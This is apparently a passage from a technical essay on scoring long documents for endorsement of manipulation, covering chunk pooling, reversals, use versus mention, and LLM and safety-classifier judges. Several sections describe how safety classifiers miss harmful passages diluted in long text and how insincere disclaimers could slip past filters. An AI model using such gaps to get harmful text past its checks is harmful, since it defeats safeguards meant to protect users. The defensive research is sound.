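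2. A small network computes a relevance value for each chunk, eᵢ = w · tanh(V hᵢ), where tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, and training sets the values in w and V.
3. A formula turns the relevance values into weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).
4. The weighted average of the vectors, z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, represents the document, and a final layer converts z into the document score.

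Training adjusts all these parts together, using only document labels, so nobody has to mark which chunk was to blame.

Suppose the network gives chunk 7 of Text A a relevance of 4 and the other chunks 0. Chunk 7 then gets a weight of 54.6/63.6, or 0.86, because exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1. If we apply the weights directly to the chunk scores for simplicity, Text A scores 0.78 instead of the mean's 0.135. In a 100-chunk version with the same relevance values, chunk 7's weight would drop to 0.36 and the document score to 0.35. Learned weights reduce dilution but don't remove it, so a network trained on short texts could still miss one bad chapter in a book.

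The example combines chunk scores, but attention pooling normally combines chunk vectors. A score reduces a chunk to one number, so an index and the coach's withdrawal can both score 0.05. Their vectors can still differ, and the final layer can use the difference. However, a model that combines vectors makes no prediction for individual chunks and may lose information about them, a drawback that *The Weakest Link Tells It All* notes for the plain average of vectors. Attention weights partly make up for this by showing which chunks influenced the result. But a high weight doesn't mean that a chunk endorses manipulation, so a developer who wanted to delete only the offending chunk would still need chunk scores.

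Ilse and colleagues compared the two approaches on microscope images of tissue. Each image had one label, and the model had to learn which patches mattered. The figures are accuracies.

| Method | Breast tissue, 58 images | Colon tissue, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of patch scores | 61% | 84% |
| Mean of patch scores | 67% | 77% |
| Maximum of patch vectors | 61% | 82% |
| Mean of patch vectors | 74% | 86% |
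| Attention pooling | 75% | 90% |

Attention pooling performed best on both sets, though by very little on breast tissue. The score-based methods were at a disadvantage because they had to learn patch scores from image labels. A developer who already has a good chunk classifier, trained on labelled chunks, wouldn't have that problem.

### Reading the chunks in order

Attention pooling ignores order, like the formulas in the previous section. If the chunks of the memoir were shuffled, each would keep its vector and its weight, and the score would stay the same. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* identifies a related weakness, the assumption that the items are independent, and adds a step that updates each item's vector using the others. That step also ignores order unless the vectors contain the chunks' positions.

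A hierarchical encoder can take order into account because one model turns each chunk into a vector and a second model processes the vectors in sequence. *Linear Classifier* (2023) describes a version for court cases that splits a document into 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, for a total of up to 8,192, and runs BERT on each segment. The second model could in principle learn to distinguish eight chunks of advice followed by a withdrawal from an apology followed by eight chunks of advice, but it would need training examples of both.

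In *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, Cabrera-Diego (2025) saved time by classifying each document from a random sample of 48 or 62 pieces of up to 128 tokens. The program kept the pieces in their original order and passed their vectors to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Legal experts had sorted about 12,400 documents into 18 types, such as treaties and witness statements. The models' F-scores, a measure like F1, were around 0.89, and with only 20 pieces the score was 0.87.

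Almost any page of a treaty looks like part of a treaty, so a sample of the text is enough to identify one. But a 51,200-token handbook has 400 pieces of 128 tokens, and if the false deadlines took up only one of them, a random sample of 48 would include it 12% of the time.

### How much training data do learned weights need?

In another experiment, Ilse and colleagues trained models to tell whether a set of handwritten digits contained a 9, which resembles looking for one bad chunk. With about ten digits per set, attention pooling clearly outperformed the other methods when the models had only 50 to 150 sets to train on. With enough data, all the methods did about equally well. Endorsement of manipulation varies far more than the shape of a 9, so learning to detect it would probably take far more examples.

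Boytsov and colleagues ran tests that come closer to the real task. They trained their models on ordinary search data, in which the relevant passage usually comes early, and tested them on the collection where it always comes later. They then trained the models further on 50,000 queries from that collection and tested them again.

| Method | Trained on ordinary data | After further training |
|---|---|---|
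| Mean of chunk scores | 0.154 | 0.365 |
| Maximum of chunk scores | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Attention over chunk vectors | 0.300 | 0.337 |
| Small transformer over chunk vectors | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer reading the text at once | 0.233 | 0.399 |

The method is a hierarchical encoder because it adds a small transformer, the kind of network that BERT and most language models use. After the further training, it was 28% better than the maximum. Before that training, it was 18% worse, apparently because it had learned to expect the relevant passage near the beginning. The maximum cannot learn this bias because it has no weights to train. It is therefore the safer choice for finding one bad section, with thresholds adjusted for length, until a developer has thousands of labelled long texts that resemble the corpus.

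Developers can construct training texts, since real handbooks with one manipulative chapter are hard to collect in such numbers. Khan and T took 761 of their short training texts and embedded each at a random position in 100 to 900 words of office boilerplate. The model trained on both the short and the embedded texts identified the right answer in 68% of cases when the passage was inside its window, compared with 41% for the version trained on short texts alone.

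The gain depended on the surrounding text. It was 19 points with more office boilerplate and 13 with encyclopedia sentences, which the model had not seen in training. There was no measurable gain when the surrounding texts came from the model's other tasks and looked much like the passage. Text A is closest to the last case, because its false deadlines sit among nine chapters of ordinary sales advice. A classifier trained on manipulative paragraphs pasted into encyclopedia articles might learn only to detect the change of subject. The constructed texts should therefore place the manipulative passage in writing about the same subject, and an equal number of texts should have a harmless passage inserted in the same way.

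## Can chunk scores reveal that a text later rejects what it recommended?

The bad advice in Text B is easy to find from its chunk scores, but the coach's withdrawal at the end is not.

### Kinds of reversal

A reversal is later text that rejects, or reframes as wrong, what earlier text appeared to endorse. The table gives an invented line for each main kind. It also includes a token disclaimer, which only looks like a reversal, and a text that first rejects manipulation and later endorses it.

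| Kind | What comes first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Renunciation by the author | A coach's advice to invent a rival buyer | "I made my living from that imaginary buyer, and I am ashamed of it." |
| Rebuttal of a quoted source | Six pages of a firm's telephone script | "None of this is true, and you can hang up as soon as you hear it." |
| Satire disclosed late | A cheerful guide to frightening pensioners | "If you were taking notes, the joke was on you." |
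| Story that shows its manipulator to be wrong | A charming salesman explains his methods | "Hale watched the widow's furniture go to auction, and could not meet her eye." |
| Token disclaimer | Two hundred pages of seduction tricks | "The publisher does not condone dishonesty. Scripts to copy out are on the next page." |
| Condemnation first, endorsement after | "I used to call this lying." | "Then I saw what it did for my commission, and I have taught it ever since." |

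In the rebuttal and the satire, the author never endorsed manipulation, and the ending makes clear how to read the earlier pages. The coach gave his advice in his own voice and then changed his mind. The token disclaimer changes nothing, because the author goes on recommending the tricks. In the last row, the early condemnation makes the endorsement stronger, because the author has considered and dismissed the objection.

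The story is probably the hardest for a low-compute classifier because its last line contains no word such as "wrong" or "sorry". The classifier would have to infer the judgement from an auction and a man who looks away.

### Two texts with the same scores

Suppose a third text, Text C, repeats the memoir's first eight chunks word for word. Chunk 9 explains how to record commissions, and chunk 10 how to file receipts. The coach in Text C recommends eight tricks and takes none of them back.

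The classifier gives the eight chunks of advice 0.80 each in both texts, because they are identical. It gives both endings 0.05, because neither a withdrawal nor a page on receipts endorses manipulation. Both texts therefore have the same list of scores:

0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05

Text B and Text C have the same list of chunk scores, so any rule that computes a document score from that list gives them the same result. This applies to the maximum, the mean and position-weighted averages, since the two lists also match in order. It also applies to a neural network trained on the score lists of a million documents. At best, such a network could learn how often texts with a given list withdraw their advice. If 2 in 100 texts with this list did so, it would give all 100 a score of about 0.98.

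A better classifier doesn't help. A perfect one would score both endings at exactly 0, so the lists would still match.

A poor classifier may produce different lists for the two texts, but the difference can be misleading. The withdrawal names the tricks it rejects, so a classifier that reacts to vocabulary might score each chunk of the withdrawal at 0.30 and each chunk on bookkeeping at 0.02. The mean would then be 0.70 for the memoir and 0.64 for Text C, so the text in which the coach apologises would get the worse score.

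The argument applies only to scores. It doesn't cover hierarchical encoders, such as the one in *Hierarchical Transformers for Long Document Classification* (2019), because they use chunk vectors, and a passage that withdraws a recommendation has a different vector from a page on receipts.

### Thwarted expectations in reviews

Researchers have met the same problem in film reviews. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan trained three kinds of word-count classifier on 700 positive and 700 negative reviews. The best got 82.9% right, while similar methods had reached 90% or more at sorting texts by topic.

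They looked for the reason and found many reviews with what they called a "thwarted expectations" narrative, in which most of the words suggest the opposite of the reviewer's verdict. One reviewer praises the plot, the actors and the supporting cast of a Stallone film, then adds: "However, it can't hold up". Another spends most of a review listing what is terrible about a Spice Girls film, then admits to loving it.

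Pang and colleagues had already tried marking each word according to whether it came from the first quarter, the middle half or the last quarter of the review. The best classifier's accuracy fell slightly, to 81.6%. They concluded that a program would need to analyze how the parts of a text relate to one another.

Reviews whose overall verdict contradicts most of their text may be rare. In *Detecting Turnarounds in Sentiment Analysis* (2013), Ramteke, Malu and colleagues had three people read 1,196 Amazon camera reviews and mark these "thwarted" ones. All three agreed on only 21, or 1.8%. Even people found the task hard, and their agreement was 98% on ordinary reviews but 70% on thwarted ones.

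Ramteke and colleagues first tried a rule that flagged a camera review as thwarted if the reviewer's opinion of the whole camera contradicted their opinions of its parts. They measured success by the area under the curve, the chance of ranking a random thwarted review above a random ordinary one. The rule scored 56%, while guessing would score 50%.

They then trained a classifier on features of the sequence of opinions, such as how often it switched between positive and negative, the longest run of each, and the first and last values. It scored 81%. However, one of its features was the review's overall verdict, which a developer would be trying to find out. Without that feature, the results dropped by 10%. All these figures are rough because there were only 21 thwarted reviews.

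Because reversals are rare, a manipulation filter that looks for them could clear more texts wrongly than correctly. Suppose that 18 of every 1,000 texts that recommend manipulation later reject it. A detector that catches 80% of these reversals, and wrongly reports them in 5% of the other texts, would clear 14 texts correctly and 49 wrongly. Reversals may well be more common in memoirs than in camera reviews, but nobody seems to have counted them.

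Opinion scores can distinguish rejection from neutral text because, unlike endorsement scores, they can be negative. "I do not recommend it" scores below zero, and a list of camera parts scores about zero.

### Weighting by discourse structure

*Better Document-level Sentiment Analysis from RST Discourse Parsing* (Bhatia, Ji and Eisenstein, 2015) tried the kind of analysis that Pang and colleagues had called for. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) divides a text into short units and links them into a tree. Most links join a main point to something that supports or qualifies it. When a reviewer concedes that a film has some beautiful scenery and then calls the film a rip-off, the second judgment is the main point.

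Their simplest method gives each unit a weight that depends on its depth d, the number of times it falls on the supporting side of a link:

weight = the larger of 0.5 and 1 − d/6

A main point has a weight of 1, and anything at depth 3 or more in the tree has a weight of 0.5. They also tested a small neural network that combines opinion scores step by step up the tree. The table shows accuracy on two sets of film reviews.

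| Method | 2,000 reviews | 50,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| List of positive and negative words | 68.3% | 74.9% |
| The same list, with depth weights | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| Trained word-count classifier | 82.4% | 81.5% |
| The same classifier, with depth weights | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| Scores combined up the tree | 84.1% | 85.6% |

Depth weights improved the crude word list by about 4 points but the trained classifier by only half a point. Combining scores up the tree worked better than depth weights. Little of that gain came from treating contrasts differently from other links (0.7 points on one set and 0.1 on the other), perhaps because the best programs then available identified the type of link correctly only 60% of the time.

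Discourse weights can separate the memoir (Text B) from Text C, because the program builds the discourse tree from the words. Suppose the program makes the withdrawal the main point of the memoir and places all eight chunks of advice at depth 3 or more. The memoir's weighted mean is then 0.55, compared with 0.72 for Text C with the advice as the main point and the bookkeeping at depth 3. The memoir still exceeds a threshold of 0.5, because the advice never loses more than half its weight.

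Other attempts had mixed results. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which the scoring of reviews improved with trees drawn by hand but not with trees drawn by a program. *Improved Document Modelling with a Neural Discourse Parser* (2019) describes a 2018 system, also built on automatic trees, that did worse than the standard methods at judging sentiment and sarcasm. Today's language models could probably draw much better trees, but it would be simpler to ask them to judge the memoir.

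### Using and mentioning harmful words

A text usually has to name what it rejects. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. An estate agent who tells a couple "another party is viewing at four" uses the sentence, while a consumer guide that quotes the sentence to warn against such agents only mentions it.

Older hate-speech classifiers often mistook a condemnation for hate when it quoted the remark it condemned. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests detectors on 3,728 short cases, including 173 of this kind. Two BERT models correctly labelled 27% and 33% of the 173 as not hateful, and Google's Perspective 16%. A fourth system, SiftNinja, got 80% right, but it also missed most of the real hate. A manipulation classifier with the same weakness would give a high score to a coach's apology that quoted his old tricks.

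Gligorić and colleagues tested later models on 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement (hate speech or misinformation) and a reply opposing it. Their results show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether a reply used the harmful words or only mentioned them, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

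They then gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step before deciding whether a text was harmful. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of real hate it caught also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%, as did the share of real misinformation, from 92.0% to 89.6%.

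GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of replies to misinformation when the replies contained quotation marks and 10% when they didn't, although quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognise. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, since people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when the disagreement was blunt, with words such as "fake" or "lies". A coach's rejection of his earlier advice would be harder to recognise if he wrote only that he would "do some things differently now".

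Small classifiers can learn part of the distinction. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence applied a slur to a woman and the other condemned the slur. They replaced every slur with the same placeholder, so classifiers could tell the sentences apart only by the surrounding words. The best word-based classifier labelled 93% of the sentences correctly, but it labelled both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs. A large language model labelled every sentence correctly, though it had already been exposed to the test's design.

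Better handling of mentions would solve the case of the quoted telephone script, as long as the chunk shows that somebody else is speaking. It wouldn't help with the memoir, because the coach gives his advice in chunks 1 to 8 entirely in his own voice. Even a classifier that never confused use with mention should score those chunks high.

### A second score for rejection

The most direct remedy is to give each chunk a second score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it rejects manipulation. The withdrawal in chunk 10 of Text B might get 0.95 and the page on receipts 0.05.

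*Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) describes a similar approach for news, in which a prompt gives a language model an article and separate labels for its headline, opening, conclusion and quotations. Each label marks that part as supporting an issue, opposing it or neutral. With labels like these, the memoir's ending would count as opposed and Text C's as neutral.

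The developer then needs a formula that uses both scores. One option is to reduce each chunk's endorsement score by the strongest rejection that comes after it, and take the largest result:

document score = the largest value of eᵢ × (1 − Rᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the endorsement score of chunk i, and Rᵢ is the highest rejection score among the chunks after it, or 0 for the last chunk. The table applies the formula to several versions of the coach's text. The first eight chunks are the same in every version except the last.

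| Version | Highest rejection score | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends by withdrawing all eight tricks (Text B) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ends with bookkeeping (Text C) | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Ends by withdrawing only the rival buyer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ends by condemning the lies of a competing firm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ends with a token disclaimer | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Condemns the tricks in chunks 1 and 2, then recommends them | 0.95 | 0.80 |

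The formula separates Text B from Text C and correctly handles the text that condemns first and recommends later. But it also classifies the texts with the three other endings as not endorsing manipulation, although they still recommend at least seven tricks.

The twin-text argument applies here too. The text in which the coach withdraws all the advice and the one in which the coach withdraws only the advice about the rival buyer have the same lists of endorsement and rejection scores, so no formula based on those lists can distinguish them. A third score might distinguish this pair, but other pairs would then match on all three.

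Relying on order also causes errors. Suppose a consumer guide opens with "The next eight pages reproduce a fraudster's script. Never follow it." The later chunks look like direct advice, and the only rejection comes before them. The formula would score the guide 0.80, the same as the coach who condemned the tricks and then went back to teaching them.

In some reversals, no single chunk would score high for rejection. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) notes that the parts of a long document may express different stances, and that there may be no single passage that settles the matter. A novel could show across thirty chapters what Hale's methods did to his customers and never condemn him.

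### Recording what the rejection covers

To deal with partial withdrawals, a developer could list each tactic that a text recommends and the chunk it comes from. When a later chunk rejects something, a language model removes the entries that the rejection covers. The document score is then the highest endorsement score among the chunks still on the list.

For Text B, "I taught all of this" covers all eight entries, so the document score is 0.05. For Text C, nothing is crossed out and the score is 0.80. If the coach withdraws only the rival-buyer trick, seven tricks remain and the score is still 0.80. This method scores all three cases correctly, as long as the model matches each rejection to the correct entries.

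The closest test of whether a model can notice that a text rejects its earlier recommendation uses documents that contradict themselves. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 449 documents that each contained one contradictory sentence and 442 that contained none. The documents averaged about 38 sentences. GPT-4o noticed a contradiction in 76% of the inconsistent documents but quoted the right sentence in only 54%. It also reported contradictions in 40% of the consistent ones.

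They then joined the inconsistent documents in pairs, so that each new document contained two contradictory sentences. They asked GPT-4o the question several times and pooled the sentences it quoted. It found both in about 5% of the documents, and the average recall they report implies that it found exactly one in about 69%. If a model did the same with the memoir, it might cross out one or two tricks and leave the rest, and the coach's full apology would have almost no effect on the score.

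Tan and colleagues partly corrected for this by deleting the sentences the model had found and asking it again. On the documents with one contradiction, this raised the share of sentences found from 54% to 63%, or to 57% when a final check removed doubtful ones. Current models would probably do much better on the memoir, because GPT-4o is old and an open apology is easier to spot than a contradiction hidden in one sentence.

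Even a perfect reader could not complete the list if the coach had written "Some of what I taught went too far", because nobody could tell which tricks he meant. The token disclaimer poses the opposite problem, because "does not condone dishonesty", taken literally, covers every trick the book teaches. The model therefore has to judge whether the publisher means it.

### A running summary

A model with a short context window can carry information forward in a summary. It summarizes chunk 1 in a few sentences, then rereads and updates that summary with each new chunk. The developer scores the final summary. For Text B, the summary might be "A former sales coach describes eight ways to pressure customers and withdraws them all", and for Text C, "A sales coach recommends eight ways to pressure customers and explains how to keep accounts".

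Most of the trouble comes from having to keep the summary short. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of summarising whole books, reports that models kept adding to a running summary and seldom removed anything, so the method needed a separate prompt to condense it. Condensing could turn "recommends calling on elderly customers when they are alone" into "gives advice on when to call". If the coach later withdrew what he had written about people living alone, the summary would not contain the recommendation he was withdrawing.

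*MemReread* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms. A model may discard an early fact before later text shows that the fact matters, and then can't recover it. The paper proposes rereading the text to solve this.

*Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a model never recording the relevant information and recording it but later losing it. In tests of a running memory built on a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of questions for which the information entered the memory stayed stable as texts got longer. This suggests that later rewriting caused most of the losses on long texts.

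*AMBER* (2026) gives an example from software that carries out tasks on websites. The program correctly noted that the most recent cancelled order was from 23 May. When it later rewrote its notes, it dropped that order and kept an older one, and it answered with an order from April. A version that could add notes but never overwrite them got the answer right. However, its notes grow with the text, so notes on a long book could exceed the context window, which the summary was meant to prevent.

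Updating the notes is easier when somebody says exactly what to remove. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) reports tests in which a document about drugs was revoked. After the system deleted the document and all the notes derived from it, none of the methods tested listed a revoked drug in 288 uses. The coach's withdrawal does not include a list of the sentences to delete.

A summary can also leave out the author's attitude. "Covers building trust, explaining prices and closing the sale" is a fair description of chunks 1 to 8, but it would fit a handbook on honest selling equally well.

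### Rescoring early chunks with the ending attached

The last remedy is to score the text a second time, with the ending attached to each early chunk. The classifier would then process chunk 2, which gives advice about illness in the family, followed by "I taught all of this for nineteen years. It was wrong". If it has learned that a withdrawal rejects earlier advice, the score might fall from 0.80 to 0.10. In Text C, the attached ending would be a page on receipts, and the same chunk would stay at 0.80.

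*ERNIE-Doc* (2020) describes a model with a similar design, which reads a long document twice so that each segment can draw on the entire text on the second pass. Attaching the ending is simpler and works with an ordinary encoder. It also puts the advice and the withdrawal side by side, which should help because the small model that Khan and T tested tended to follow the later of two conflicting passages only when they were adjacent.

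The second pass takes a moderate amount of extra compute. The first pass over the memoir takes 5,120 tokens, and rescoring the eight flagged chunks, each with a 512-token ending attached, takes another 8,192. The total is 2.6 times the first pass alone. Texts without flagged chunks need no second pass.

This method fails if the last chunk is an index or an order form. The developer can instead attach the chunk with the highest rejection score, but this also fails for a novel whose judgement is spread over many chapters. A partial withdrawal is less of a problem than for the formula, because the classifier can detect that "I should never have invented rival buyers" has nothing to do with illness in the family.

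A lightweight classifier may not make that comparison, however. If every apology in its training data takes back all the advice before it, the classifier will probably learn that any apology lowers the score. It would then give a low score to the text with the partial withdrawal, and very likely to the one with the token disclaimer too. The training examples therefore need to include apologies for something else, disclaimers that the text goes on to ignore, and withdrawals that leave most of the advice in place.

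### Should a sincere rejection clear the text?

Even if one of these methods works and the developer knows that the coach sincerely withdraws all eight tricks, people can still disagree about whether the memoir should pass.

People who would clear the memoir can point out that the score is meant to measure endorsement, and that the memoir as a whole argues against manipulation. Gligorić and colleagues make the related argument that deleting replies to hate speech removes a chance to correct false claims and may silence the people the hate was aimed at.

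The instructions remain usable after the apology, so some would still flag the text. But a court report that prints Mr Hale's notes in full is plainly depiction, even though the instructions in it are also usable.

The memoir does differ from the court report in tone, since for eight chunks the coach presents the tricks as clever and kind. The line "You can let that work for you" conveys an attitude as well as a method. Whether the ending counteracts that attitude for a model trained on the memoir depends partly on how much of the text the model processes at once.

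A text's later rejection of what it recommended may also be insincere. Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content may spread disguised as a reply that opposes it, and that speakers can use mentions to hide what they really mean. The publisher of a seduction guide could similarly add a moving last page that rejects the guide's advice. This is a serious problem for a website that moderates posts, because its users know the rules and can word their posts to evade them. It matters less for pretraining data, because few people who wrote old sales manuals were thinking about how a filter would score them.

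The case for clearing a text is stronger when the score is meant to measure endorsement, provided that the text explicitly withdraws everything it recommended. The developer should still keep the chunk scores, since a cleared document can contain passages that need treatment.

One possible treatment is rewriting, which Maini and colleagues used to keep useful information that deletion would lose. A language model could move the coach's regret next to each trick: "I used to ask after the family first, because a worried man signs sooner. He trusted me, and I took advantage of it." Every chunk would then include the coach's rejection of the trick it describes, so even the maximum of the chunk scores would give the right answer. But the text would no longer be the coach's own, and a careless rewrite could attribute an apology to an author who never made one.

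## Does a language model that reads the whole text judge it better?

Most remedies for reversals add information from the rest of the text to a chunk. A large language model can instead read all 5,120 tokens of the memoir at once and give it a document score. According to *ChunkRank*, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, enough for a text more than twice as long as the median book in Freeburg's census.

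A language model that reads the whole text can connect "I taught all of this" in chunk 10 of Text B with the eight tricks being retracted, and it can detect that Text C contains no retraction. It can also recognise Mr Hale's sales notes as evidence in a trial, even if the words that introduce them are many pages away. GPT-4o judged whole web pages with a prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote.

The handbook is harder for a language model that judges the whole text at once. The two telling sentences in chunk 7 make up about 1% of the text, and the model has to detect them among nine chapters of decent advice.

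### Finding harmful sentences among harmless ones

Faeze Ghorbanpour and Alexander Fraser tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). They took harmful and harmless sentences from three collections of online comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity, and shuffled them together into inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They numbered the sentences and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones, repeating each setting 128 times with different sentences.

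| Test | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Harmful sentences filled 5% to 50% of an input of fixed length | Precision and recall rose with the share |
| Dilution | They added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, up to 200 sentences in all | Precision and recall fell |
| Position | All the harmful sentences were in the first, middle or last third | Models found them most reliably at the start and least reliably at the end |
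| Explicitness | The harm was openly stated or only implied | Models found implied harm less often |

The results on position had some exceptions, as Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the start on two of the three collections. In the test of share, Qwen2.5 and Mistral also read inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and the pattern was the same.

Qwen2.5 had trouble detecting implied harm even when it judged one sentence at a time. It found 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. Polite advice to invent a deadline is more like the implicitly offensive sentences.

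Ghorbanpour and Fraser also compared long inputs with single sentences. When LLaMA-3 judged each sentence separately, it found 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. With long inputs, the models flagged less, which lowered recall but sometimes raised precision in inputs of up to 1,500 tokens. They flagged about the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. A judge like this might estimate how much of a handbook is harmful but fail to identify the harmful chunks.

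All three models date from 2024. The shuffled comments also contain no connected argument in which one sentence explains or withdraws another, so reading them together has little of the benefit it would have for the memoir. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of whole-text judging much better than its benefits.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Small specialised models have not judged long texts better by reading them whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 safety classifiers, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. They placed a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and measured how often each classifier flagged the result. Text A, at about 3,800 words, is close in length to the texts in the middle column.

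| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 76% | 45% | 25% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | under 1% |

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled the input with copies of the unsafe passage. Average recall at 32,768 words was then 67.5% instead of 25%, so dilution caused most of the loss.

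Chen and colleagues split long inputs into pieces of 64 to 512 words, tuned the piece size for each input length, and flagged an input if any piece was unsafe. This raised the average F1 of six of the classifiers on the longest inputs from 40% to 79%. But they had already removed every Wikipedia passage flagged by at least one of a set of safety classifiers, which left few harmless pieces that could cause a false alarm. The same method would do worse on ordinary text, and worse still on consumer advice about sales tricks.

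Large general-purpose models cope much better with padding. *Trained Agentic Context Management* says that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, the standard test of finding items in long inputs. It adds that these models have not yet saturated OOLONG, a newer test, and that having too many items to track can overwhelm a single model.

The evidence is mixed on whether a passage's position affects how well a model uses it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and varied the position of the one that answered a question. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, hid the decisive sentence in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model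 that picks from given answers instead of writing text) all did worst when that sentence was near the middle. Both studies tested a DeepSeek-V4 model, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. A single sentence is easier to miss than a whole document, and the advice in chunk 7 is only two sentences long.

Duan and colleagues also found that all three models lost accuracy as inputs grew. On one set of long documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000.

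The text around a passage may matter more than the document's length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports tests of five models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on retrieving a stated fact. With neutral filler, four of them stayed at 97% accuracy or above up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. When statements in the same form as the fact replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Neutral filler hurt performance much more in *LongGuard*, perhaps because the models had to look for anything unsafe, which is a less specific target than a particular fact.

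*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) found the same weakness in much stronger models. Models had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time when it reasoned at length first, and 25% of the time when it didn't. Its success rate with reasoning fell to 1% when eight near-misses were scattered through the list, but was 98% when the near-misses were next to the right answer.

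Searching random letter strings is very different from reading prose, and many of the failures came from a limit on how much the model could write. On words taken from real documents, scattered near-misses lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49%. Still, Text A is full of near-misses. A handbook that explains prices may mention a dozen genuine deadlines, and the judge has to find the deadline that staff are told to announce "even in weeks when it does not" apply.

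### Whole papers against 500-word chunks

*Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban Systems Management* (Rodriguez, Sanan and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on ten papers about digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems such as a city's water supply. Three people decided whether each paper discussed each of 17 characteristics, such as who owns the data. Three OpenAI models answered the same questions, both from the whole paper and from 500-word chunks. In the chunked version, a paper counted as discussing a characteristic if any chunk did, which is the maximum rule applied to yes-or-no answers. Each model answered 15 times, and its most common answer counted.

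| Model | Recall, whole paper | Recall, chunks | Accuracy, whole paper | Accuracy, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| o1-mini | 72% | 95% | 72% | 87% |

Chunking detected more of the characteristics that were present, but it also produced many false positives. With chunks, GPT-4o correctly identified only 48% of the negatives and o1-mini 45%, the lowest rates of the six combinations. There were only about 24 negatives, so the differences between combinations were not statistically significant.

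The high accuracy of chunking depends on how common the characteristics were. The human coders answered yes 86% of the time, so a program that always answered yes would have come within two percentage points of GPT-4o's accuracy with chunks. Endorsement of manipulation is presumably rare. If 1% of texts endorsed it, a judge that caught 95% of those and correctly passed 48% of the rest would flag more than half of the collection, and only about one in 55 flagged texts would endorse manipulation.

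The question Rodriguez and colleagues asked also suits scoring by chunk. If one chunk discusses data ownership, the paper does too, whatever comes later. Looking for the false deadlines in Text A is a similar task. Deciding whether the coach in Text B still stands by his advice is different, and the comparison offers no evidence either way about that kind of judgment.

The models are also old. *ChunkRank* compared the two approaches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that chunking improved neither accuracy nor cost for documents that fit in the model's context window. That test used factual questions, so it too is weak evidence about stance, but it suggests that some of the gain from chunking in 2025 came from compensating for weaknesses that are smaller in newer models.

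### A prompt that asks for evidence before the score

A developer can reduce both kinds of error by making the judge list the relevant passages before it gives a number. Here is a possible prompt for a text with numbered chunks:

> 1. Quote every passage that recommends or approves of influencing people by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them, or treats this as normal. Give the chunk number and name the speaker.
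> 2. Quote every passage that rejects such practices. For each one, list the passages from step 1 that it rejects.
> 3. For each passage from step 1, state the author's final position.
> 4. Score from 0 to 1 how strongly the author still endorses manipulation at the end of the text. One passage that the author still endorses is enough for a high score.

Correct answers for the two invented texts would look like this:

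| Step | Text A, the handbook | Text B, the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | One, in chunk 7, in the handbook's own voice | Eight, in chunks 1 to 8, in the coach's own voice |
| Rejections | None | Chunk 9 calls the methods wrong, and chunk 10 withdraws all eight |
| Final position | Approves of the false deadline | Rejects all eight tricks |
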